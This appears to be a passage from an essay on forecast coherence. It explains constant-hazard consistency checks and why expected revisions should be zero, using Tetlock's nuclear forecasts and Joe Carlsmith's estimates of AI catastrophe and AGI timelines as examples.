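Tetlock and colleagues applied this formula to the forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Someone who gave a country a 20% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within five years should have given it 36% within ten and 67% within 25. The forecasters' answers differed from the formula's results by about eight percentage points on average. When the five-year forecast was 10% or more, the forecasts for longer periods were mostly lower than the formula implied, as if people had anchored on their first answer.

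Such a gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because the formula assumes the risk stays constant. An AI forecaster could reasonably think AGI is much more likely to arrive in the early 2030s than in the early 2050s, for example if she expects spending on computing power to peak and then fall. Answers are definitely incoherent only if no pattern of risk could produce them, such as a cumulative probability that falls over time.

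Joe Carlsmith, who has studied AI risk for Open Philanthropy, found a conflict in his forecasts. In 2021 he estimated a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by 2070 and a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by then. Since he thought the catastrophe required such AI, the two figures implied a risk of about 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.65) if such AI existed by then. But when he imagined facing machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

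Carlsmith could tell from the check that at least one of his beliefs had to change, but not which one. He could have kept the 5% and decided that advanced AI was less likely, or less frightening, than he had thought. Coherent forecasts can also be badly wrong. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2300 will pass every test of this kind if all their other answers are consistent with that date.

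It is also unclear whether coherent forecasters are more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that they are, because the nuclear specialists were more accurate than the generalists and their forecasts also seemed to follow the formula more closely. But in a regression, the two groups' distance from the formula did not differ significantly (p = 0.31).

### Predictable revisions

Forecasts made at different times should fit together too. Suppose a forecaster now gives an event probability p and is about to receive some news. For each possible piece of news, she can work out what her new probability would be. By the ordinary rules of probability,

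p = sum over all possible news of (chance of that news × probability after it)

A rational forecaster's current forecast equals the average of her possible future forecasts, so her expected revision is zero. If she expected her forecast to rise on average, she should have raised it already.

A forecaster may know which way her forecast will probably move even if she expects no change on average. Suppose her forecast is 10%, with a 20% chance of rising to 40% and an 80% chance of falling to 2.5%. The fall is more likely but the rise is larger, so her next forecast will still average 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%.

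The rule also limits how often forecasts can rise steeply. If a forecast of p has a chance c of reaching x times p, this contributes c × x × p to the average, which can't exceed p, so c can't exceed 1 ÷ x. For example, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double. Carlsmith applies this to a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. That person should see at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of ever putting the risk above 0.2%. A sceptic who expects AI to improve a lot and would be alarmed to see it can't consistently hold such a low number today.

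In an example Carlsmith wrote before GPT-6 existed, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% because nothing frightening has happened yet, they are ignoring their own prediction of how they will react. Carlsmith suspects that many people make this mistake because a future AI system seems abstract until they have used it.

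A forecaster can remove such a conflict by revising the present estimate or by discounting the later reaction, which might be the mistaken one. Someone with a fear of flying, for example, may know that they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on board, and they shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. Carlsmith trusts his future self more about AI because that self will have seen more evidence, but he calls this a judgment call.

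Some people should also expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely but only slightly dangerous should become more worried as AGI gets closer, and less worried if it proves safe. But the rise should be modest, and a jump from 8% to 50% would need further explanation.

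A single run of upward revisions is therefore weak evidence of bias. The forecaster who started at 10% had a one-in-five chance of ending up at 40%, so reaching 40% would not mean she had made an error. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled, which under the rule should have been less than 50% likely. He thinks he may have received enough worrying evidence to justify the change, or may have been wrong in 2021.

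A change in a median date is even harder to interpret, because the rule applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that AGI is easy and will arrive in 2035, and a 40% chance that it is hard and will arrive in 2075. Her median is 2035. If she learns which is true, her median will either stay at 2035 or move to 2075. Her expected future median is therefore 0.6 × 2035 + 0.4 × 2075, or 2051, even though her present forecast is rational. ESPAI's 13-year jump is also hard to interpret because different people answered each survey. A better test for bias would track the same people's probabilities of AGI by a fixed year.

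They would also need many independent questions. In the example that starts at 10%, the standard deviation of a single revision is 15 percentage points. Over 50 independent questions like it, the average revision would have a standard deviation of 15 ÷ √50, or about two points. An average rise of six points would be strong evidence that the forecasters had started too low. But if all 50 answers depended on the same piece of AI news, there would be a one-in-five chance that they would all rise by 30 points, even if no one had made a mistake.
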